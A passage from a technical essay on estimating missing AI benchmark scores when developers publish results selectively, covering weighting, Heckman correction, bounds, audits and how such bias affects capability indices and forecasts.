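The excess grows slowly after the first few runs, reaching only 2.5 standard deviations even with 100 runs. Choosing between prompts, harnesses or model variants can raise a score by more, but repeating the test removes only the part of that gain due to luck.

If all developers publish the best of five runs, the estimates also predict the best of five. They are useful for forecasting the scores in the next launch post, but too high for an outside tester who runs the evaluation once. A hold-out test doesn't reveal this bias, because the held-out scores are also the best of five. It also understates the error in predicting a single run, because the best of several runs varies less than a single run does. For the best of ten, the standard deviation is 0.59 times that of a single run.

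If only one developer reports the best of several runs, the excess goes mostly into its models' offsets, as does the bias from selective publication. The two biases add up when the developer also withholds bad results. In the five-point example, picking the best of five runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points would add about 1.7 points to the 8.0-point overshoot, if predictions are compared with a single run of each undisclosed evaluation.

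### An experiment with scores hidden on purpose

To test the effect of selection, Lin and Lin used a matrix with 99.6% of its cells filled, containing the scores of 30 older model configurations on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. They kept a quarter, a half or three quarters of the scores in each training column and varied which scores were more likely to be kept. In the setting that most favoured high scores, a score one standard deviation above the column's average was about seven times as likely to be picked in each draw as an average score.

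They then fitted one overall ability value per model and measured how well it ranked the models on 25 tasks that they had left out. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 would be no better than chance:

| Scores more likely to stay | A quarter kept | Half kept | Three quarters kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, strong preference | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Low, mild preference | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
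| No preference | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| High, mild preference | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| High, strong preference | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

With a quarter of the scores, a strong preference for high ones lowered the correlation from 0.17 to 0.11, and a strong preference for low ones lowered it to 0.07. Models moved an average of 3.7 places from their ranking in the complete data when the scores were chosen at random, 5.0 when the choice favoured high scores and 6.6 when it favoured low ones. Weighting the tasks equally led to losses similar to those with Lin and Lin's own weighting, so the problem isn't specific to their method.

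Having more scores didn't make up for selecting high ones. Using three quarters of the scores, chosen with a strong preference for high ones, produced a slightly worse ranking of the models than using a random quarter (0.15 compared with 0.17). The comparison is rough because each figure averages only three random draws.

The experiment is good evidence that selection by score can damage a ranking, but it doesn't measure the overshoot in the five-point example. Lin and Lin selected on the whole score, which mixes general ability with the deviation. A rank correlation is also unaffected by any error that is the same for every model, such as a column of estimates that are all 8 points too high. The correlations were low even without selection, and the models come from just three families, so the losses may differ in size for current frontier models. Lin and Lin add that the results missing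 from their public matrix, WildScores, remain unknown, so the experiment can't show how strongly real developers select.

They also copied the pattern of gaps from WildScores onto BIG-bench, without looking at the BIG-bench scores. The correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.08. Having few scores, unevenly spread over models and evaluations, can therefore lower the correlation a lot even when nobody selects for good results on the tasks in question. A poor ranking from public data isn't by itself evidence of selective publication.

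### Bias from a source matrix

Estimates that use factors from a source matrix can also pick up its bias. Jalan and colleagues proved an error bound in which more target scores can't make up for errors in the source. Their theory doesn't cover selective publication, but biased factor values or loadings would enter the estimates in the same way.

In the earlier one-factor example, selective publication would not bias the estimate if it inflated every source score by the same proportion. Two target scores on evaluation 1 gave a multiplier of 0.79, and the estimate for model 3 on evaluation 2 was 0.79 × 3 × 2 = 4.75. If every source score were 10% higher, the multiplier would fall to 0.72, which would offset the inflation and leave the estimate at 4.75.

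Now suppose that developers were selective only on evaluation 2, so that its loading appears to be 2.2 instead of 2. The target scores are all on evaluation 1, so the multiplier stays at 0.79 and the estimate rises by the full 10%, to 5.23. Similarly, model 1 has no target scores, so if its developer's selectivity raised its factor value from 1 to 1.1, both of its target estimates would be 10% too high.

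An inflated factor value causes less error for model 3, whose score on evaluation 1 is visible in the target. Raising the value from 3 to 3.3 lowers the multiplier to 0.74, and the estimate on evaluation 2 becomes 4.87, less than 3% too high. So target scores reduce the error somewhat, but only in the rows and columns that have them, and the main reason to use a source matrix is to fill the ones that don't. An empty column also needs an average from elsewhere. If that average comes from selectively published source scores, it raises every estimate in the column, as an inflated average does within a single matrix.

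## Correcting for selective publication or bounding its effect

Recovering withheld scores from published ones requires an assumption about how developers choose what to publish. The mildest assumption is that the choice depends only on things outsiders can see. If it depends on the score itself, correcting for it requires either modeling the choice or reporting a range of possible scores. Collecting new data can replace the assumption.

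### Weighting scores by their chance of publication

Suppose developers publish an evaluation for most strong models and few weak ones. Each published weak-model score then has to stand in for several missing ones, so it should count for more. Inverse propensity weighting does this by giving each published cell a weight of 1/p, where p is its propensity, the probability that the developer publishes it. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied this idea to matrix completion for film, song and clothing ratings. In BenchPress, it would change the quantity to minimise to

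∑ (x − g − a − c − u₁v₁ − u₂v₂)² / p + 0.1 × (∑u² + ∑v²)

The averages behind g, a and c would need the same weights, because BenchPress calculates them before this step.

The weights can also correct a hold-out test. Suppose a method's error is 2 points on a cell with a propensity of 80% and 6 points on a cell with a propensity of 20%, so the average over both cells is 4. The weighted estimate adds up error/p for the published cells and divides by two, the number of cells:

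| Published cells | Chance | Plain average error | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 64% | 2 | 1.25 |
| Both | 16% | 4 | 16.25 |
| Only the second | 4% | 6 | 15 |
| Neither | 16% | – | 0 |

Multiplying each weighted estimate by its probability and adding the results gives exactly 4, while the plain average is only 2.6 in the cases where it exists. But every weighted estimate in the table is far from 4. Weighting removes the bias but increases random error, so it needs many cells and works badly when some propensities are tiny. Schnabel and colleagues also describe a version that divides by the sum of the weights, which usually varies less but has a small bias.

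One test of the method used a full table of film ratings, of which only 5% were revealed, with low ratings less likely to appear. Two sets of predictions had true average errors of 0.102 and 0.026 stars. Estimates from the visible ratings alone were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look much better. The weighted estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

The researchers set the propensities themselves in that test, but for AI scores they must be estimated. *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion* (Ma and Chen, 2019) estimates them using only the pattern of filled and empty cells. Its method replaces each filled cell with 1 and each empty cell with 0, then fits a smooth, roughly low-rank matrix of probabilities. The pattern is fully observed, and the method needs no information about the rows and columns. In the paper's experiments, weights from this method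 usually led to predictions at least as good as those from two methods that do need such information.

The method seems suited to public AI scores, where new models tend to have scores on new evaluations and old models on old ones. However, Ma and Chen's guarantee is too loose for a matrix of this size. For 84 models and 133 evaluations, even if every cell had a 23.3% chance of being visible, their upper bound on the mean squared error of the estimated probabilities would be about 2.5, although that error can never exceed 1. They also assume that every cell has some chance of being visible. A developer's private test has no chance of appearing for a competitor's model, so weighting cannot correct for those missing scores.

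The estimated propensities don't have to be exact. If the true propensity is 20% and the estimate is 40%, such cells count on average for half as much as they should. Schnabel and colleagues show that overestimating small propensities can even help, because it avoids huge weights.

### Why weighting fails when the score matters

Suppose the factors imply a score of 70, half of the results are 74 and half are 66, and developers publish 80% of the 74s and 20% of the 66s. The published average is then 72.4. Developers publish half of these results overall, so weights based only on which scores are missing would all be equal and leave the average at 72.4. Weighting the 74s by 1/0.8 and the 66s by 1/0.2 would give 70, but outsiders don't know those two rates. If developers never published a 66, weighting couldn't correct the average even with known rates, because there would be no 66s to weight.

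Weighting can also worsen coverage. In Howe's simulations, selection had already cut the coverage of the 90% intervals to 64.4% in the region with the fewest visible cases. Weights based on the exact propensities given everything observable cut it further, to 43.1%. Cases in that region were visible mostly because of unusually good luck, and the weights made those cases count for more.

### Letting the propensity depend on the score

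The alternative is to model how the chance of publication depends on the score. *Matrix completion with data-dependent missingness probabilities* (2021) takes this approach. The simplest such model uses one curve for the whole table to relate each score to its chance of publication. For example, a score of 80 might have a 60% chance and a score of 50 a 20% chance.

If the score matrix is low rank, a researcher can learn part of such a curve. The fitted factors give a rough estimate of every score, so the researcher can compare how often cells with estimates near 80 and near 50 are filled. But this only shows how publication depends on the part of the score that the factors explain. It can't show whether developers are more likely to publish a 74 than a 66 when the factors predict 70 for both, and that kind of selection causes most of the bias.

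Published scores alone aren't enough to settle this either. If the published results for such models average 72, the explained part might be 72 with no selection, or 70 with some selection. Choosing between these requires assuming a particular shape for the distribution of the deviations.

Jointly modelling the ratings and which ratings are missing can give worse predictions than ignoring why ratings are missing. Schnabel and colleagues compared their weighted matrix factorisation with an earlier Bayesian model of this joint kind, using song ratings. On randomly chosen songs, the joint model's mean squared error was 2.18, compared with 1.89 for ordinary matrix factorisation, which makes no correction for missing ratings, and 0.99 for the weighted version.

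### Heckman's two equations

The formula for the gap between published and withheld scores comes from Heckman's model, which can also correct the estimates. One equation predicts a developer's inclination to publish from observable features, and the other predicts the score. The parts that the two equations leave unexplained have correlation r. The two-step version of the method works like this:

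1. Predict publication from the observable features, using all cells, filled and empty. This gives each cell a publication probability p.
2. For each published cell, calculate λ = φ(a)/p, with φ(a) as in the formula for the gap. λ is large when publication was unlikely. It is 0.35 for a probability of 80% and 1.40 for 20%.
3. Regress the published scores on their usual predictors and on λ. The coefficient of λ estimates r × σ.
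4. Predict missing scores from the usual predictors alone, leaving λ out.

The third step works because selection raises the average published score by r × σ × λ.

Suppose the factors imply the same score for two groups of results. The first group comes from launch posts with room for 80% of the results and the second from posts with room for only 20%, and the amount of room is unrelated to the scores. The published averages are 71.05 and 74.2, and the values of λ are 0.35 and 1.40. The averages differ by 3.15 points and the λ values by 1.05, so the coefficient on λ is 3. Subtracting 3λ from each average gives 70 for both groups, which is the score the factors imply.

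If results were selected for publication, those in the crowded posts should look better, because only the best ones were included. This comparison works only if the room in a post affects which results are published but not the scores themselves. Economists call such a variable an instrument. If the longer posts were mostly about stronger models, model strength would also affect the difference between the two averages, and we couldn't tell how much of the 3.15 points came from selection.

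In Howe's simulations with an instrument, the two-step correction raised the coverage of the 90% intervals to 88.9% and removed almost all the bias. Without an instrument, the predictions were still badly biased after correction, and the estimated correlation was 0.14 when the true value was 0.9. One version of the correction still covered 84.7% of outcomes, but only because its intervals were very wide, so checking coverage alone would not have revealed that it had failed.

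Howe tried to estimate r from Papers with Code, using the eight datasets that papers reported most often for each task. The score and publication equations used exactly the same inputs, a method's results on the other datasets and an offset for each dataset. The estimation therefore had no instrument, which would explain why 8 of the 13 estimates ended up at +1 or −1. Howe presents the exercise as a caution and not as an estimate of selective reporting.

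Howe suggests using the page limits of conferences and journals or the release dates of datasets as instruments. Page limits suit academic papers because a strict limit forces researchers to drop results. They don't work well for launch posts, because a company can choose the length of its table after seeing the scores.

Release dates are more promising for frontier models. A developer may leave out an evaluation that appeared a week before launch simply because it had no time to run it. But the date can affect the score too. New evaluations are often harder, and old ones are more likely to have leaked into the training data. Adjusting for an evaluation's average score accounts for difficulty that is the same for every model, but not for leaks, which help some models more than others. A researcher could avoid leaks by using only evaluations released after a model's training data ended, then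 compare those released well before launch with those released just before it. Few evaluations would qualify for any one model, so the researcher would have to pool data from many launches.

### Bounds that need almost no assumptions

Without an instrument, it is more honest to bound the bias than to correct for it. Suppose 60% of models have a published score on an evaluation scored from 0 to 100, and those scores average 70. The average over all models would be 0.6 × 70 = 42 if every missing score were 0, and 42 + 0.4 × 100 = 82 if every missing score were 100. The true average must lie between 42 and 82, whatever the developers' reasons for publishing or withholding scores.

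The width of the range in points equals the percentage of missing scores. With 23.3% of the cells filled, the range would be almost 77 points wide. For a single missing score, the range is 0 to 100.

Mild assumptions can narrow the range a lot. If the missing scores are no better on average than the published ones, the upper limit in the example falls from 82 to 70. If they also average at least 50, perhaps because even the weakest models score about 50, the lower limit rises to 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62. The resulting range of 62 to 70 is narrow enough to be useful, and a reader who doubts either assumption can use the original limit in its place.

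### A sensitivity table

For single scores, it is more practical to assume a strength of selection and see how far the estimates move. The formula for the gap between published and unpublished deviations gives these results when developers publish 23.3% of their results and σ is 5 points:

| Correlation between deviation and publication | Average published deviation (points) | Average unpublished deviation (points) | Gap (points) |
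|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.7 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | +2.0 | −0.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | +3.3 | −1.0 | 4.3 |

The last column shows how much a method fitted to published scores would overestimate a withheld result. For an evaluation that nobody ran, the overestimate is the average published deviation in the second column.

The 23.3% is the share of cells filled in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's May 2026 matrix. It is only a stand-in for the share of results that developers publish, because most of the empty cells are probably evaluations nobody ran. The gap for withheld results barely depends on that share, but the overestimate for evaluations nobody ran depends on it more. With a correlation of 0.3, that overestimate would fall from 2.0 points to 0.5 if developers published 80% of what they run.

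A σ of 5 points may be too low. BenchPress's median error of 4.63 points would correspond to a standard deviation of about 6.9 if the errors were normally distributed. Part of that spread comes from errors in the fit, but using 6.9 for σ would raise the three gaps to 1.2, 3.5 and 5.9 points.

The table also shows how strong selection would have to be to change a conclusion. Suppose the estimate for a withheld result is 55 and a forecaster cares whether the true score is above 50. A correlation of about 0.58 would close that 5-point gap. Epoch AI's comparison of reported and unreported benchmarks found little sign of a general bias, which is evidence against a correlation that high across the whole public record, but not for a particular developer or topic.

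### Unreported outcomes in medicine

Medical researchers have a very similar problem, because a clinical trial may measure ten outcomes and report only those on which the treatment worked. Burgwinkel, Fontana and Held (2026), in *Adjusting for Outcome Reporting Bias in Meta-analysis*, first fill in the unreported results many times with random draws, as if they were missing at random. They then weight each set of draws by exp(−δ × the sum of the drawn results), so sets with poorer results count for more. δ measures how strongly a good result favours reporting, and a δ of 0 means that results are missing at random. They repeat the analysis over a range of δ values rather than estimating δ from the data.

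The weights follow from assuming that each extra point multiplies the odds of reporting a result by the same factor. If the estimate for a single score is normally distributed, weighting the draws this way lowers their mean by δ times the variance.

For example, the typical BenchPress interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's missing HLE score ran from about 41 to 69, which implies a standard deviation of about 8.5 points around 55. If the odds of publication double with every 10 points, δ is 0.069 and the estimate falls to 50, while doubling with every 5 points lowers it to 45. Both corrections apply only if OpenAI ran HLE on the model.

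On real clinical data, Burgwinkel and colleagues found that the adjustment consistently moved estimated treatment effects towards less extreme values. They also have a version for two related outcomes that uses the reported outcome to help fill in the unreported one, much as matrix completion uses one evaluation to predict another.

The most widely used medical method, by Copas and colleagues, starts by classifying each unreported outcome as having no, low or high risk of bias. A collector of AI scores could do the same and set δ according to why each score is missing, using 0 for a test that didn't exist when the model launched and a larger value for one that the developer had reported for every earlier model.

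Unreported results are easier to identify in medicine than in AI. The medical correction methods assume that the number of patients in each trial is known even when the result is not. Registered protocols also often list the outcomes a trial was supposed to measure, whereas AI developers rarely say which evaluations they ran.

### Random outside evaluations

An outside tester can avoid these assumptions by picking empty cells at random and running the evaluations. Developers' decisions then don't affect which cells are tested, so the average error on those cells is a fair estimate of the average error on all the cells they were picked from. This works only if the selection is random. Jalan and colleagues, and Smola, choose measurements that make the other estimates more precise, and cells chosen that way may not be typical of the empty ones.

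Even a small random sample can correct a large biased one. With such a sample, Schnabel and colleagues can estimate propensities that depend on the score:

chance of publishing a given score = (share of published results with that score × share of all results published) / (share of all results with that score)

Only the denominator has to be estimated from random data. In the example with scores of 74 and 66, 80% of the published results are 74s and developers publish half of all results. If half the results in a random sample are 74s, the estimated chance of publishing a 74 is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 80%, which is correct. For the song ratings, Schnabel and colleagues had more than 300,000 ratings that listeners chose to give, and used about 2,700 ratings of randomly chosen songs to estimate the propensities. This was enough to cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99.

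An audit of AI scores might also be practical. If single prediction errors have a standard deviation of 6.9 points, their average over 50 random cells has a standard error of about one point. That would be just enough to detect a 2-point overestimate, the size the sensitivity table gives at a correlation of 0.3 for evaluations nobody ran. Detecting a 1-point overestimate would take about 200 cells.

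The tester should also rerun some randomly chosen published cells. A different harness or prompt could lower every score by two points, and without reruns this would look like selective publication. Selective publication would show up as a larger overestimate on the empty cells than on the rerun ones. But the audit can't include retired models, unreleased systems or private tests, which account for many of the gaps that people most want to fill.

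### Lists fixed in advance

Developers could remove the problem themselves by announcing, before they test a model, which evaluations they will run, and then publishing every result. Scores on other tests would still be missing, but the published ones would no longer be a favourable selection from a larger set. If developers announced the list after testing, they could run everything privately and list only the evaluations on which the model did well.

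Medicine's experience suggests that someone would also need to check compliance. Burgwinkel and colleagues cite a review of 137 trials in five leading medical journals, in which 25 had discrepancies in their main outcome even though registration is mandatory. They also note that registered trials have a lower risk of biased reporting, so registration seems to help.

### Testing old predictions against newer scores

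Some evidence on selective publication may already be available in the two released versions of the BenchPress data. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Fit BenchPress to the May 2026 matrix and save its estimates for the empty cells.
2. Find the cells that have a score in the August 2026 data, and drop any score that someone had published before the May collection.
3. Subtract each new score from its estimate.
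4. Compare the average differences for scores from the model's own developer, from competing developers and from independent testers.

The split is possible because the data include each score's web address and source type, and each model's provider. If developers select favourable results, the estimates should be about right for the scores they publish on their own models, since the data behind the estimates were selected in the same kind of way, but too high for scores from independent testers. With a correlation of 0.3 and the assumptions of the sensitivity table, the difference would be about 2 points, or slightly more if the testers had published some results that developers withheld. The estimates might be even further above the scores that a company publishes for its competitors' models.

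Differences in protocol could produce the same pattern. The August data also include alternative scores for many cells. Where a developer and an independent tester both scored the same model on the same evaluation, the researcher can measure how much the difference in protocol changes the score and subtract that from the result.

Independent testers don't choose cells at random either. They tend to run popular tests on popular models, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about rarely reported safety evaluations. But the comparison requires no new testing, and it could give the first rough idea of which row of the sensitivity table to use.

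### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends mainly on what the collector knows about the gap:

| What is known | What to do |
|---|---|
| Release dates, cost or model size explain the gap | Use ordinary matrix completion, with inverse propensity weights if some kinds of cell are much rarer than others |
| Something affected publication but not the score | Use Heckman's correction, and discard it if the correlation ends up at +1 or −1 |
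| The developer probably ran the test and withheld the result | Lower the estimate by the gap for several correlations, and show all the results |
| Nobody outside knows whether the developer ran the test | Give a range from the uncorrected estimate to the lowered one |
| Only an average matters, and most of the scores are public | Calculate the lowest and highest possible averages |
| An important decision depends on one score | Ask the developer for the result or run the test |

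In rows about lowering an estimate, the correction goes the other way if the developer would rather publish low scores.

Sol's missing HLE score belongs in the fourth row. With correlations of up to 0.5, the range runs from about 51 to 55. That range is narrow compared with the ordinary prediction error of about 14 points either way, so the correction changes little for a single score. It matters more for an average over many missing scores, because the random errors largely cancel out but the bias from selective publication does not.

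## Building forecasts on estimated scores

Most forecasts of AI progress combine many scores, usually into an index of ability to which the forecaster fits a trend. The forecaster uses the trend to estimate when AI will reach some level, or the probability that it will do so by a given date. Random errors in the scores partly cancel out when they are combined, so bias is the greater concern.

### One ability number from incomplete scores

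The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the main index of this kind in use. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives index values for 264 models. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind funded. That paper used a smaller table of 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with about 19% of the cells filled.

Each model has one ability number, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score, as a fraction, is

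1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability C equals the difficulty D should score 50%. The logit of the expected score is αC − αD, so this is a low-rank model with a single factor C and loading α.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. One is WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to write working code, and the other is ARC-AGI:

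| Ability (ECI points) | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

If we knew these slopes and difficulties, a score of 72% on ARC-AGI would imply an ability of about 150 and a WeirdML score of about 59%. Because they are unknown, Epoch estimates them together with the abilities from the available scores. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty doesn't change any expected score, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

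The original version minimised squared errors. The current one is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for every other model's ability.

Neither version needs a full table, and a forecaster should keep estimated scores out of the fit. Entering the predicted 59% as a WeirdML result would leave the model's ability estimate at 150 but narrow its interval, even though no one had run a second test.

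A single ability score also doesn't capture how one developer's models differ from another's. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1, Claude Opus 5 scores 161.6 and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5. A curve through the two Claude models' HLE scores in OpenAI's table would put Sol's HLE score just under 64, because the curve does not account for Astra's weak HLE result.

### What Epoch's rules do under selective publication

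Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report. It tries to reduce the problem by running some tests itself and taking other results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whatever the outcome. Only 14 of the 59 benchmarks rely on developers' reports, and most of those are older tests such as MMLU. The index is therefore probably less exposed to selective publication than a matrix built mainly from release posts.

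When a model has scores on a benchmark at several settings, such as different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch uses the highest. This suits an index of what models can do at their best, but it inflates scores, as publishing the best of several runs does. This inflation matters most when some models have more settings than others. Newer models often offer several levels of reasoning effort, so the rule may slightly exaggerate progress over time.

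How much an inflated score raises the index depends on the benchmark's slope, α. Near a score of 50%, one index point corresponds to about 25α percentage points, which is 2 points on WeirdML and 5.25 on ARC-AGI. If a model's ability were estimated from only one of these benchmarks, a score 4 points too high would raise it by 2.0 index points on WeirdML or 0.8 on ARC-AGI. If every model's score on a benchmark were inflated equally, the fit would mostly lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty and change the ability estimates little. Selection that inflates some models' scores more than others distorts the ability estimates more.

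Epoch also drops models with fewer than four benchmark scores. The *Methodology* page gives a stricter rule, requiring at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes provide little information about ability. These rules reduce noise but don't correct for selection. In the earlier example where developers published only positive deviations, four published scores would still be 4.0 points too high on average, the same as a single score.

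The minimum can also remove a model whose developer withholds most of its results. Removing a weak model hardly affects a trend through the best models. But if the developer withholds most results for the strongest model so far, perhaps because it considers them too sensitive to publish, the index will understate how far the frontier has moved.

### From an index to a trend

Epoch AI fits its trend to the models that set a new record when they came out. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year in the earlier trend for non-reasoning models. The newer trend is fitted to only 13 models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5.

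The line reaches 170 at the start of January 2027. For 12 November 2026 it gives 168.0, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record-setting model. The interval accounts for uncertainty in the index values and the scatter of models around the line.

On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is at the very top of the forecast interval. Only about one record in twenty should be that high or higher. Progress may have sped up, but this is a single model. Epoch also seems to have changed its method in the meantime. The September page uses repeated resampling, while the *Methodology* page describes a Bayesian fit.

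A model's index value can change even when the model doesn't, because Epoch refits all the values as new scores arrive. According to *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* in The Decoder, Opus 5 had an index of 159 at its release in July, and Sol was ahead of Fable 5. By September, Opus 5 was at 161.6 and Fable 5 had passed Sol. Opus 5's rise of 2.6 points equals about two months of progress at the current rate.

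Fitting the trend only to record-setting models also biases it upward. If the record is 159 and two new models both have a true ability of 160, but estimates of 158 and 162, only the overestimated one enters the trend. The bias also makes the trend steeper if the number of competing models grows over time.

Forecasters also have to choose the shape of the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight shapes, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and accelerating curves. It fitted each shape to the earlier data and measured how well that shape predicted the next six months. The separate lines did best on three of the four measures of progress, but several accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so the growth rate remains uncertain. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

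### Forecasting a particular benchmark

An index has no direct meaning for most readers, so forecasters often convert it back into a benchmark score. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) first fitted a straight line from release date to a general measure of ability, using only the best models at each date. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from that measure to the benchmark score, using all the models they had.

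They tried two measures, the first principal component of benchmark scores and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena. The first principal component is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, much like the general-capability factor. The Elo rating comes from users' votes.

To test the methods, they divided 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the next one. These are the root mean square errors for frontier models across six benchmarks:

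| Starting point | No intermediate measure | Through Elo | Through the first principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 points | 9.5 points | 8.2 points |
| Training compute | 11.9 points | 19.7 points | 10.5 points |

An intermediate measure helped when the forecast started from the release date. But there were few frontier models to test on, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the test errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

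Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo for the real forecasts because almost every public frontier model has a rating, even if its developer reports few benchmark scores. Using Elo reduces the problem of missing scores, but it exposes the forecasts to the effects of private testing on Chatbot Arena.

They made separate forecasts for a simple harness of their own, which they ran on 17 models, and for the best public results. The difference was large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their harness and 62.2% with the best public one. In February 2025 they forecast the following:

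| Benchmark | Harness | Score in January 2026 | Date of reaching 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | simple | 54% | January 2028 |
| SWE-bench Verified | best public | 87% | March 2026 |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | simple | 55% | June 2027 |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | best public | 66% | December 2026 |

The forecast of 87% was about six points too high. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists developers' scores of 80.9% for Opus 4.5 and 80.0% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and 80.9% was still the best published score in February. Six points is a respectable error for a forecast made almost a year ahead. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the forecast might instead be too low, because they hadn't accounted for models that reason at length.

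The forecast date for reaching 90% was probably a few months early. CodingFleet, a vendor's blog and a weak source, lists successive Claude records of 80.9%, 87.6%, 88.6% and 93.9%. If the last belongs to Fable 5, the record passed 90% on 9 June 2026, well inside the forecast's 95% interval of October 2025 to September 2027.

The meaning of a score above 90% is less clear. The forecast assumed that a perfect model would score 100%, but OpenAI later found flawed problems that may limit legitimate scores to about 84%. If so, the forecast could be close to the published score but still wrong about coding ability.

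Nobody seems to have published a check of the Cybench forecasts. Epoch takes its Cybench scores from developers' reports, so they include only results that developers chose to release. Because hacking is a dangerous capability, developers may have reasons to withhold high scores as well as low ones, so it is unclear which way any selection would skew the results. Checking the forecasts for the simple harness would require running that harness on newer models.

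### How bias changes a trend

If a forecaster's estimates are always 5 points too high and true scores rise by 20 points a year, the estimates rise at the correct rate but reach any threshold 5/20 of a year, or three months, too early.

A bias that grows over time is worse than a constant one because it also changes the slope of the trend. If true scores rise from 30 to 70 over two years while the overestimate grows from 2 points to 6, the estimates rise from 32 to 76, which is 22 points a year instead of 20. At these rates, the true scores reach 90 in another 12 months, but the estimates reach it in (90 − 76)/22 years, or about 7.6 months. The forecast is therefore more than four months early, and the error is larger for higher thresholds.

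The bias could grow if developers became more selective about which scores they published, or if they ran more private tests and published a smaller share of them. It could also shrink as independent testers covered more models, which would make the trend look too flat. A forecaster can check whether the bias is changing by fitting separate trends to developers' scores and independent scores. A widening gap would suggest growing selection, though changes in evaluation harnesses could produce the same pattern.

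Filling many gaps with estimates from one matrix also makes the trend look more certain than it is. If BenchPress overestimates a developer's general strength, it overestimates all of that developer's missing scores. Ten such estimates contain much less information than ten test results, so a trend interval calculated as if the estimates were independent will be too narrow.

### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

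A regulator might want to know whether an undisclosed score is above 50. If the estimate is 48 with a standard error of 5, the threshold is 0.4 standard errors above the estimate. With normally distributed errors, the chance that the true score exceeds 50 is 34%.

Now suppose the developer ran the test, perhaps one of a dangerous capability, and withheld the result. The table shows a 4-point correction for selection in each direction. The last column uses a standard error of 8.5 points, which is closer to that of a typical BenchPress estimate:

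| Results the developer tends to withhold | Corrected estimate | Chance of exceeding 50, standard error 5 | Chance of exceeding 50, standard error 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither high nor low | 48 | 34% | 41% |
| Low scores | 44 | 12% | 24% |
| High scores | 52 | 66% | 59% |

With the smaller standard error, the probability ranges from 12% to 66% depending on the assumption about selection, which could easily change a decision. For example, if overlooking a dangerous model would be four times as bad as requesting a result unnecessarily, the regulator should ask for the result whenever the probability is above 20%, as it is in two of the three cases. With the larger standard error, the probability is above 20% in every case, so the regulator should ask even without knowing which results the developer prefers to hide.

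### Reporting the forecast

Readers can't judge a forecast unless they can tell which scores came from tests. Forecasters should mark all estimated scores, in charts as well as tables, and show the trend with and without them. They should also give each estimate an uncertainty interval and state the assumption it relies on about which scores go undisclosed.

The forecast should also name the publication that will settle it. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* is a good example. It resolves to the highest score that Epoch reports as of 31 December 2026. If Epoch revises its method, the resolver uses the latest official scores, but may adjust them if their meaning has changed. Without such a rule, a revision like the one for Opus 5 could decide whether a close forecast counts as correct.

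An entry for Sol's missing HLE score might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 55 (estimated, no published result) |
| 90% interval | 41 to 69 |
| Assumed selection | None. If OpenAI withheld the result, a correlation of 0.5 would lower the estimate to about 51 |
| What will settle it | The first score for Sol with tools that OpenAI publishes under the protocol of its September 2026 table |
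| If no score appears by the end of 2027 | Record the forecast as unresolved |

The last field matters because developers also determine which forecasts anyone can check. If OpenAI published Sol's score only when it was good, forecasts that were too high would tend to stay unresolved. Forecasters should therefore report how many of their forecasts are unresolved alongside their accuracy on the others.
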